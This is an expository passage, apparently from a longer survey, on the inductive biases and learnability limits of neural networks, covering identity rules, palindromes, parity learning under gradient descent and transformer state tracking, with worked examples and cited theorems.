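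Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, describe in general what networks learn when an input bit never changes during training. They write the two values of a bit as +1 and −1, so every function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. If x₁ is always 1 in training, then x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, which has degree 3, gives the same outputs as x₂ + x₃x₄, which has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues prove that three simplified kinds of network learn the solution with the least weight on high-degree products. Their experiments show the same tendency in one type of transformer, though very large learning rates can weaken it.

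For the last digit in Marcus's task, copying has degree 1 and a constant has degree 0, so this bias favours the constant. A lemma in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) states that the lowest-degree solution never depends on an input that did not vary in training. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) relates the resulting error to the influence of the frozen bit, which is the share of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the correct answer. In copying, flipping the last bit always changes the last output, so its influence is the highest possible.

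The convolutional layer learned the task from the same 16 examples, so the ambiguity in the data cannot fully explain the plain layer's failure. The two layers resolve that ambiguity differently because their inductive biases differ. "Copy every digit" is a shorter program than "copy every digit except the last and write 0 there", but the plain layer needs fewer nonzero weights for the second rule. For this reason, Joar Skalse has brought the example into the debate about whether deep learning favours short programs.

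### The objection that the task has no right answer

According to Mitchell and colleagues, many readers ridiculed the task when Marcus brought it up again in 2018. The objection was that if the data permit 2⁸⁰ functions, a network that learns one of them has made no mistake. Marcus had already conceded this in 1998, calling the network's answer "a perfectly reasonable induction" because the last digit is never 1 in the training set. His complaint was that people generalise differently, which matters if the network is meant to model people.

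Mitchell and Bowers add that people succeed only because they recognise the format. They notice that the same digits occur in every position, and they match the positions on the left with those on the right. If each position had its own pair of arbitrary symbols and the output listed the positions in a scrambled order, people would have little idea what to do with a new symbol. A fully connected network starts with the same problem, because nothing in its design indicates that input 5 corresponds to output 5.

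Training examples usually vary in only some of the ways that new cases will, so learners often meet this kind of gap. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. If A contradicts B then B contradicts A, so the order should not matter. The network recognised 86% of the contradictions in a standard test set but only 78% when the two sentences were swapped. A version with this symmetry built into its decision recognised 86% and 85% respectively.

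The objection is logically correct, so the experiment does not prove that networks cannot copy. The result is still interesting because the task shows a plain network's inductive bias unusually clearly.

### A theorem about unseen letters

So far the difficulty has come from an input that is always 0. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove a broader result that also applies when every input is active. In their example, the two-letter words AA, GG, LL and MM are good, while AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people told this will say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z has appeared before.

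Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be some transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the same data with every word transformed and every rating left alone. The theorem has two conditions:

1. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Transforming the training words and the test word together makes no difference to the rating.
2. τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training data as they were.

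It follows that

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first equality uses condition 2 and the second uses condition 1. The learner must therefore give w and τ(w) the same rating.

Suppose τ swaps Y and Z when either is the second letter, and otherwise leaves the word unchanged. No training word contains Y or Z, so condition 2 holds. Since τ turns YY into YZ, any learner that meets condition 1 gives the two words the same rating and cannot have learned the rule.

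Whether a network meets condition 1 depends on how the letters are encoded. In a one-hot code, each letter has its own input, which is 1 for that letter and 0 for all others, so exchanging Y and Z exchanges two inputs. In a fully connected network, the starting weights of all inputs come from the same distribution, so this exchange makes no systematic difference. Because those weights are random, the equality holds for the distribution of ratings over many training runs, not for each run. Brugiapaglia and colleagues extend the argument to every transformation that rotates or reflects the space of inputs. Their result holds for any number of layers, assuming ordinary gradient descent, with or without weight decay, and starting weights drawn from a bell curve.

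The theorem also extends the three-digit argument to deep networks. Changing the sign of the last input leaves every even number unchanged, because its last digit is 0 and −0 = 0. So, on average, a network trained on even numbers must respond the same way to +1 and −1 in the last place, whereas a network that had learned to copy would return +1 and −1 respectively.

### What happens with different letter codes

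Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested the theorem on networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. The training set had 24 matching words, from AA to XX, and 48 random non-matching ones. They repeated the experiment 40 times for each network with three codes, each representing a letter as 26 numbers. The first was the one-hot code, the second assigned each letter a random direction at right angles to all the others, and the third set three randomly chosen bits to 1 for each letter.

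All the networks learned the training words almost perfectly, but with the one-hot code their ratings of YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY showed no sign of the rule. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which the average ratings were about 0.3 for YY and ZZ, compared with nearly 1 for AA. Adding layers did not help in that version either.

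The random orthogonal code failed as well, and this is the more informative failure. Under that code almost every input is nonzero for every letter, so no weights go untrained for want of a signal. But a reflection can still exchange the codes of Y and Z while leaving all other letters in place, and this is what the theorem needs. (The networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. Strictly, the theorem's proof for rotated codes does not cover it, but the outcome was as predicted.)

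With the three-bit code, the networks partly generalised. They rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though the ratings were not close to the correct values of 1 and 0. Under this code, Y shares some active bits with, say, B and K, and Z shares others with different letters. Rotations and reflections preserve these overlaps, so in general none of them can swap Y and Z while leaving the other letters unchanged. The theorem therefore does not apply, and what the network has learned about B and K carries over to Y.

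Weight sharing can also solve this problem. Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to tell three-word sequences of the form ABA ("ga ti ga") from the form ABB ("ga ti ti"), and tested them on sequences of entirely new words in a one-hot code. A plain network scored 45%, about chance, while a network that applied the same weights to every word in the vocabulary scored 100%. The shared weights distinguish only the positions in which a word occurs, so swapping two words in one position but not in the others changes what the network computes. Condition 1 therefore fails, and the network can learn the rule.

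### Equality when every bit varies

Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, tested whether networks still fail when no letter or bit is missing from the training data. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of ten ReLU units to say whether two strings of n bits are equal. Half of the pairs were equal, and three quarters of the pairs were used for training. On the remaining pairs, the networks scored between 37% and 75% depending on n, while guessing would score 50%.

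A network with one hidden layer can compute whether two bit strings are equal, and *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) gives an explicit solution. Learning the function is harder because a single bit carries no information about whether the strings are equal. The network has to use pairs of bits, and for two strings of ten bits it must find the ten relevant pairs among 190. Weyde and Kopparti supplied these pairs by hand, adding fixed units that compute |x − y| for corresponding bits. With these units in the hidden layer, accuracy was 100% at every length.

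In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019), Kopparti and Weyde then tested whether ordinary changes to the network or its training data would help. Plain networks' accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of 50% for strings of 2 to 100 bits. Using five hidden layers raised accuracy to 61% for three-bit strings, but widening the layers had no effect. Accuracy stayed at 50 to 52% even when every test string appeared in the unequal training pairs. It reached at most 68% when the training set held 95% of the ten-bit data.

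These networks were small and trained for only 20 passes through the data, and later work with more varied data got different results. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) trained a plain MLP on 10,000 batches of 128 pairs to recognise whether two symbols were the same. Half of the symbols appeared only in the test. With few symbols the MLP generalised poorly, but with more than about 4,096 it was nearly perfect on the unseen ones. This is compatible with the invariance theorem if the symbols' codes overlap, as they must when there are more symbols than inputs.

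How a network trains also matters. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, distinguish rich training, in which the hidden units change substantially, from lazy training, in which they stay close to their random starting state. Their theory and image experiments link rich training to judgements based on sameness, and lazy training to judgements based on how the objects look. A plain network can therefore learn equality without built-in comparisons, but it needs far more varied examples than a network that has them.

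### Palindromes with two hidden units

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, like 011110. To test for one, a network must check whether the first half of the string equals the second half reversed, so the task is equality with the bits paired differently. The two tasks should be equally hard for a fully connected network, because it has no built-in order of inputs.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the modern way of training networks widely known, used six-bit palindromes as an example. A single unit cannot detect them, because no bit on its own is evidence for or against symmetry. The trained network needed only two hidden units. Apart from small rounding differences, the first of them receives

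14.2(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄).

For a palindrome all three differences are 0, so the sum is 0. For any other string the sum is not 0, because the weights are close to the ratio 4 : 1 : 2. Dividing the sum by 3.6 gives about 4p − q + 2r, where p, q and r are the differences, each −1, 0 or 1. This can be zero only if q is even, so q must be 0. Then r = −2p, so p and r must also be 0. The second hidden unit has the same weights with opposite signs, so whenever the string is not a palindrome, one of the two units switches on and turns the output off.

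In effect the network reads each half as a binary number and compares the two. The construction works for any even length. With ReLU units and m pairs of bits, let s be the sum of 2^(i−1)·(xᵢ − x₂ₘ₊₁₋ᵢ) over i from 1 to m. Then

1 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

is 1 for palindromes and 0 or less for all other strings. In their report of the previous year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, say that two hidden units were always enough for the various lengths they tried.

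The drawback is that the weights double with each additional pair. For 100 bits, the largest is 2⁴⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, times the smallest. No other choice of weights avoids exponential growth, because with m pairs the 2ᵐ possible halves must all give different sums. Whole-number weights of size at most W allow no more than mW + 1 different sums, so W must be at least (2ᵐ − 1)/m. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number only up to 2²⁴, so beyond 48 bits, rounding can hide a mismatch in the pair with the smallest weight. The 1985 report describes a related difficulty in another task, where a single unit had to represent several patterns as different levels of activity. The more patterns there are, the smaller the differences that the network has to distinguish.

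With more hidden units, the network doesn't need large weights. Two ReLU units per pair compute |xᵢ − x₂ₘ₊₁₋ᵢ|, and the output is 1 minus the sum of these values. A string of 100 bits then takes 100 hidden units with weights of 1 and −1. A compact network without loops can therefore recognise palindromes as well as copy strings, and its size grows only in proportion to the length of the string.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained their network with 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible strings, so they had no unseen strings to test whether it could learn the rule from part of the data. Weyde and Kopparti held strings back when they asked networks to recognise whether one three-bit string was the reverse of another, which is equivalent to recognising six-bit palindromes. In the 2019 experiments plain networks scored 50%. Adding the comparison units that had solved equality raised this only to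 58%, because they compare bits in the same position, and only the middle bit keeps its position when a string is reversed. The result is weak evidence about palindromes in general, since only eight of the 64 strings are palindromes and a training set drawn from part of the 64 contains very few. Longer strings allow more palindromes, but a smaller fraction of the strings are palindromes. Among random strings of 100 bits the fraction is one in 2⁵⁰, so a training set would almost certainly contain none, and a network could do very well by always answering no.

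## Parity: whether the number of ones is odd

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A program needs one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1:

```
p = 0
for bit in x: p = p XOR bit
return p
```

On the input 1011, the running parity p takes the values 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. Parity is the smallest example of tracking a changing state. Half of all strings have an odd number of ones, so a network that always gives the same answer does no better than chance. In a palindrome task, always answering "no" would be right for most strings, because few strings are palindromes.

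### Computing parity by counting

Parity depends on how many ones a string contains but not on their order, and this gives a network a way around the loop. Take n hidden units that each output 1 or 0, and let unit k switch on when the input contains at least k ones. All the input weights are 1, and only the thresholds differ. The output unit adds the hidden units with alternating signs:

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + …

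The string 1011 contains three ones, so h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1, h₄ is 0, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. A string with s ones switches on the first s units, so the sum is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025) show in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a single hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units can also compute the parity of any k inputs. The overall size of the weights grows no faster than k^1.5, whereas the palindrome network with two hidden units needed weights that doubled with every pair of bits.

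Extra layers make the network smaller still. A network can count the ones in a string of up to 1,024 bits, divide the count by 1,024, and pass the result through ten of Telgarsky's tent-map layers, which return 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Together, the ten layers need only 20 ReLU units. Since such a small network can compute parity, the difficulty must lie in learning it.

### No credit for a nearly correct guess

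In the standard learning problem, someone picks a subset S of the n input bits and labels random strings with the parity of the bits in S. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings without being told S, which could be any of 2ⁿ subsets.

If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the parity of the bits in S is their product, p_S(x). Multiplying two different parities cancels every bit they share, since (−1)² = 1, and leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of them. This product is +1 on exactly half of all strings, so any two different parities agree on exactly half of them. A learner that has correctly identified 49 of the 50 relevant bits therefore still predicts no better than chance.

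For most functions that networks learn well, a partly correct solution already does better than guessing. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, give the example of recognising objects in a photograph. The objects correlate with whether the photograph was taken outdoors, which in turn correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network probably computes something slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, and training can improve on it.

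### How little the gradient reveals

Gradient descent works by following such small correlations, and for parities they are almost absent. Let N(x) be the network's output and g(x) its derivative with respect to one weight. If the loss is ½(N(x) − p_S(x))², averaged over all strings, its slope in the direction of that weight is

average of N(x)·g(x) − average of p_S(x)·g(x).

Only the second term depends on S. The parities are perpendicular, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero, and there are as many parities as strings. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of the squared second term over all 2ⁿ subsets equals the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the squared term is therefore only 2⁻ⁿ times that average.

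With 30 bits, the part of the slope that depends on S is about 1/32,768 of the typical size of g. An estimate of the slope from m random examples has an error of about 1/√m of the typical size of g, which is larger than the part that depends on S until m reaches around 2³⁰, or about a billion. With 100 bits, that part is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the typical size of g.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this bound. If the target is drawn at random from a family of mutually uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G² divided by the number of functions in the family, where G measures the size of the network's derivatives. The theorem holds for every architecture, whatever its depth or width.

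They also tested the prediction by training networks to compute the parity of a random subset of n inputs, for various n. Each network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to express any parity of n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as n grew. Around n = 30, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

The same limit applies to all statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through averages known to limited precision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, to learn arbitrary parities, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers.

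### Solving for the subset with linear algebra

A shortage of data is not the cause of the failure. Return to bits written as 0 and 1, and let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Every labelled example is then a linear equation in the unknowns vᵢ, with addition modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0). Suppose a learner sees three examples of three bits each:

- 110 has label 1, so v₁ + v₂ = 1.
- 011 has label 1, so v₂ + v₃ = 1.
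- 111 has label 0, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives v₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so S consists of bits 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving systems of equations, and its running time grows only as about n³.

Slightly more than n random examples are enough to identify the correct subset. A wrong subset matches each label with probability ½, so the chance that any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong subsets matches n + 10 labels is below 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For 100 bits, 110 examples are almost always enough. Gradient descent still does not find the answer, even though the training data determine it, unlike in Marcus's copying task.

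Elimination succeeds because it uses every label exactly, whereas gradient descent averages over examples. But using labels exactly also makes elimination sensitive to errors in them. If one label in ten is wrong, only about one in 38,000 sets of 100 equations is free of errors. For noisy labels, *From Approximation to Emergence* cites an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that runs in subexponential but not polynomial time.

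Training on one example at a time avoids the averaging, in principle. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that SGD with single examples can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. The proof starts from a specially built network whose weight updates carry out the steps of that algorithm, so the designer has in effect programmed the learning method into it. When gradients are averaged over large batches and have a little noise, no starting network works for random parities of k bits unless k stays constant as n grows.

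### When the subset is known in advance

The gradient argument relies on there being many possible targets. If there is only one, such as the parity of all n bits, the bound does not show that it is hard to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point this out and add that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

Plain networks also fail to learn this fixed target. Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper describes an experiment with images made of 13 by 13 squares, where each square was black with probability ½. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. An MLP with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units learned 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed fewer than 200 images to find the rule.

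Symmetry explains part of this. A fully connected network with independent random starting weights treats all its inputs alike, so the parity of any particular 50 of 100 bits is as hard to learn as the parity of 50 bits chosen at random. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits, but only one way to choose all 100, so the symmetry argument fails for the full parity, and Shoshani and Shamir had to prove its hardness differently.

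In their proof, Shoshani and Shamir analyze each hidden unit separately. When a ReLU unit is off, its weights have no effect on the output, so the gradient for these weights depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the unit is on. If all the unit's weights are equal, it turns on when the number of ones passes some threshold. Even and odd strings then do not quite cancel, and for 100 bits the correlation can be about 0.04. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, even and odd strings are almost equally common whether the unit is on or off. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the squared correlation for k relevant bits then averages less than 6e^(−k/4), so a typical correlation for 100 bits is below 0.00001.

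From such a start, gradient descent with a little added noise moves almost as if it followed the noise alone. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a loss that rewards correlation with the target. Unless the number of steps or the size of the network is exponential in k, training leaves the correlation between output and parity exponentially close to zero. The theorem's constants are loose. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps, and starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies to the full parity only for inputs of about 2,200 bits or more, while in practice training already fails at a few dozen.

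### Starting weights of plus and minus one

Changing how the initial weights are drawn can make the full parity easy to learn. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size learns it in a polynomial number of steps when each initial weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They also prove that such a network does not learn it at all in that time when the initial weights are drawn from a bell curve.

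The reason is that with inputs and weights of ±1, each product wᵢxᵢ is also ±1, so the sum of these products determines how many of them are −1. Whether that number is even or odd determines the product of all the wᵢxᵢ, which equals the parity of x times a fixed sign. Every hidden unit therefore starts with a count that determines the parity, much like the hand-built network with n threshold units. Only the output weights still need training, and one step of gradient descent is enough with about n⁴ hidden units.

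The advantage disappears quickly when the weights deviate from ±1. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units on the parity of 50 bits, with Gaussian noise added to the starting weights, and accuracy fell as the noise grew. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, the network still learned something at 50 bits, but not with longer strings. Training also failed when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when a third or a half of the ±1 weights were set to zero.

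In these experiments the network, the target and the training method stayed the same. The length of a function's program and the size of the smallest network that computes it are therefore not enough to predict whether training will find the function.

### Sparse parities

If only a few bits matter, there are far fewer candidate subsets. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100. According to results summarised by Abbe and colleagues, two-layer networks can learn the parity of a fixed number k of relevant bits from roughly n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 3 and n = 100, this is on the order of 10,000 examples, while Gaussian elimination needs about 110.

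When a network learns a sparse parity, its accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises suddenly. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes the explanation given by Barak and colleagues. At the start, the gradients for the relevant inputs differ slightly from those for the others. Each step enlarges the relevant weights a little. This progress does not show in the loss, but accuracy jumps once the weights are large enough.

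All these results assume that every string is equally likely. If ones and zeros are unbalanced, single relevant bits become correlated with the label. Suppose each bit, written as ±1, is +1 three quarters of the time, so its average is ½. For a parity of three bits, the product of a relevant bit and the label then averages (½)² = 0.25, while for an irrelevant bit it averages (½)⁴ = 0.0625. A few hundred examples are enough for a learner to tell the two kinds of bit apart. The difference still shrinks exponentially as the number of relevant bits grows.

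### Hard to learn without bad local minima

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that parity can be hard even when gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights increases the loss although better settings exist elsewhere. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node multiplies the outputs of its children and takes weighted sums of the products. A binary tree with an XOR table at each of its n − 1 nodes computes the parity of n bits.

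For any target that the tree can express, they prove that every local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest that give the same output. Without this condition, any imperfect setting of the weights still has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the two main theorems with the proof assistant Lean. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the family of all parities, which these trees can express, in polynomially many steps.

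Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from flat regions around saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction leads down. For the parity of all n bits, they examine the setting in which every table entry is ½, so the output is the same for all inputs. To correlate with parity, the output must depend on every bit at once, so all n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree have to move away from ½. The resulting gain is a product of at least n/2 small changes. Within a distance r of the saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), which for 64 bits and r = 0.1 is 10⁻³³ times the constant. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training passes through these flat regions.

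### Sensitivity and transformers

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace an additional difficulty, specific to transformers, to a property called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given input is the number of bits that, flipped alone, would change the answer. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs.

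The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. For the majority of three bits, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six strings have sensitivity 2, so the average is 1.5. For the majority of n bits, the average grows as √n. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible.

Attention makes high sensitivity hard to achieve because it takes weighted averages over positions. If it spreads its weight evenly over n positions, flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n. A later step called layer normalisation can amplify this difference, because it divides the numbers at each position by their spread, which may be small. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity this way, but they could not find such a solution through training.

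Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer to compute parity, its weights or its amplification must grow with the input length n. Specifically, the average squared amplification, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the attention weights, must grow almost as fast as √n. Their bound requires no growth for majority or for the first bit. They also show that amplification makes a transformer sensitive to small changes in its weights. If a transformer with wide layers outputs +1 or −1 for the parity of very long strings, a random change to its weights, however small, alters the output by an average squared amount close to 1, about as much as replacing every output with 0 would.

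The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, very steep minima of the loss. Neither gradient descent nor choosing weights at random is likely to find them. The result also explains why trained networks generalise poorly to longer strings. Even if some exact setting works at every length, a trained network that deviates from it slightly will fail on long enough strings.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the weights affect the output. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For three other functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. On strings of 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss for parity dropped to zero.

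The theorems concern the limit of long inputs and the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. They apply only to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. In most language models, positions can attend only to earlier ones, a case Hahn and Rofin leave open.

Language models can get the parity of very short strings wrong when they have to answer immediately. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, to give only the answer. The model was right on every string of up to four bits but answered 1 for 11000, which contains two ones, so the answer should have been 0. Sato measures the length up to which a model makes no errors, so a single mistake sets the limit.

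### MLPs and transformers on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared the two architectures on learning the parity of a random half of n bits. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both reliably learned parities for n = 16. The examples covered only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, so both networks learned the parity rather than one of the many other functions that fit the examples. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 26 examples to find the parity.

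More data helped the MLP, which reached n = 22 with 80,000 examples, but hurt the transformer, which failed beyond n = 10 when trained on a fresh batch of strings at every step. The transformer's results at n = 18 show why more data hurt it.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training accuracy | 10,000 steps: test accuracy | Steps in proportion to data: training accuracy | Steps in proportion to data: test accuracy |
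|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the data. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in that many steps. When Paren raised the number of steps in proportion to the data, the larger set gave perfect results. More varied data still slowed learning on harder targets. At n = 22, the transformer reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Starting with a tenth of the data and adding the rest near the end of training also helped.

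Paren then made some of the labels wrong. The transformer performed better than the MLP with wrong labels, which the MLP tended to memorise, but worse when n was large.

These differences do not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and a lower learning rate. It was also trained with weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), while the MLP used neither. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some targets and fail on others, and cautions against treating the comparison as a contest.

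### Writing down the running parity

Parity becomes easy when a network can write down intermediate results. For 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, the successive values of p in the loop. Each new value is the XOR of the previous one and the next input bit, so it depends on two bits instead of n. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded regardless of string length. When they trained transformers this way, sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity grows with length in other tasks too, including computing a median.

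The steps can also form a tree. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) splits a parity of k bits into XORs of two, which takes k − 1 intermediate values in about log₂ k rounds. Eight bits need seven values in three rounds. If training supplies the correct value at every step, the network only has to learn parities of two bits. A set of 100 bits has 4,950 pairs but 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so the gradient for each step contains a usable signal.

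*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper bound on the test error for the full parity. The bound grows linearly with the length of the string when the model writes out the steps, and exponentially when it answers in one pass. It assumes that the learner finds weights at least as small and as insensitive to change as those of a hand-built transformer. Because it is only an upper bound, the actual error in one pass may not grow exponentially.

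Intermediate steps could help by letting the network run its layers many times and by giving more detailed feedback during training. Parity does not strictly need the extra passes, since one pass has enough depth to compute it. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add up a list of numbers modulo 60 (parity is the same task modulo 2). Even with 128 numbers, the models gave the right answer in a single pass. Much of the benefit for parity therefore probably comes from the feedback.

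An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supports this for a network that writes out no steps. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the k slopes. A network trained only on that label learned more slowly as k grew, until it made no visible progress in 20,000 iterations. When the loss also included the slope of each image, 2,500 iterations were enough.

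Giving such feedback requires knowing the intermediate answers. For the full parity, a short program can generate them. For an unknown subset S, the running parity reveals which positions belong to S, because it changes exactly when the network reads a 1 at one of them. A learner that receives these values has a far easier problem than one that sees only the final label.

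## Following a changing state through a long sequence

Parity needs one bit of memory, and the order of the input bits makes no difference to the answer. Many other loops depend on order. Take five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and a list of instructions that each exchange the cups in two places. A program updates the arrangement once per instruction:

```
cups = [A, B, C, D, E]
for (i, j) in swaps: exchange cups[i] and cups[j]
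return cups
```

For the list (1 2), (2 3), (1 4), (3 5), the row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, DCABE and finally DCEBA. Reversing the order of the first two instructions gives DAECB instead, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine the final row. The program still needs little memory, because five cups have only 120 arrangements, which fit in seven bits.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes state tracking as working out the state of the world after a sequence of updates. Following the variables in a computer program is one example. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on an open language model, lists the shell game and following chess moves written in some notations among the hardest cases.

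### Grouping the swaps in a tree

A transformer can imitate the loop directly, but this takes one layer per instruction, because attention in a given layer reads only what the layer below has computed at each position. If the first layer works out the row after one swap, the second can work out the row after two, and so on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives an example of the same obstacle in ordinary text. A model may recognise only in its deep layers that "bank" means a river bank, and the shallow layers at later words cannot use that information.

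A network can instead combine the instructions before applying them. The first two swaps together turn any row into its 2nd, 3rd, 1st, 4th and 5th cups, in that order, or 23145 for short. The last two together give 42513. Neither calculation depends on the other, so the network can do both at once. Applying 42513 to BCADE, the row after the first two swaps, gives DCEBA as before.

Combining sixteen swaps in pairs gives eight results, which combine into four, then two, then one, so the tree has four levels. A million swaps need 20 levels. Each combination is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, however long the list is.

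The same method works for any loop with a small memory. It lists where each instruction sends every possible state, then combines the lists in pairs. But a memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so the lists are too long to write out unless the updates have special structure, as the tent map does. The tree is therefore not a general way to shorten a million rounds of a complicated `step` on a long string.

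*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can carry out this kind of computation if the number of times they repeat their layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. They can then recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a program with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. A transformer with a fixed depth d can do the same for inputs up to a length that grows exponentially with d. Widening the network instead would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

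Logarithmic depth has limits too. Even depth that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length is not enough to evaluate arbitrary circuits, unless NC = P. That would mean every problem solvable in polynomial time also has circuits of polynomial size and such small depth, which few researchers expect.

### Shortcuts of constant depth

Some loops need even fewer layers. Suppose a toy car is on a circular track with eight stops, numbered 0 to 7. The instruction F moves the car forward one stop, and T turns it around. Order matters, since FT and TF leave the car at different stops, but two rounds of counting can still replace the loop. The first round counts the turns before each F. If the count is even, that move is +1, and if it is odd, the move is −1. The second round adds up the moves. For FFTFFF, the moves are +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1, so a car that started at stop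 0 ends at stop 7.

Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied such shortcuts in general. According to the summary of their results in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), transformers of logarithmic depth can simulate every finite-state machine, and wider transformers of constant depth can simulate a large class of machines called solvable. This class includes the car on the track and shuffles of four cups, though the shortcut for four cups needs more rounds. It does not include shuffles of five cups.

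### Two classes of circuits

Circuit depth explains why the fifth cup matters. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Complexity theorists compare how depth grows with the number of input bits, n, while the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits made of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. The tree for five cups is such a circuit, since it has about log₂ n levels and each level has a fixed depth.

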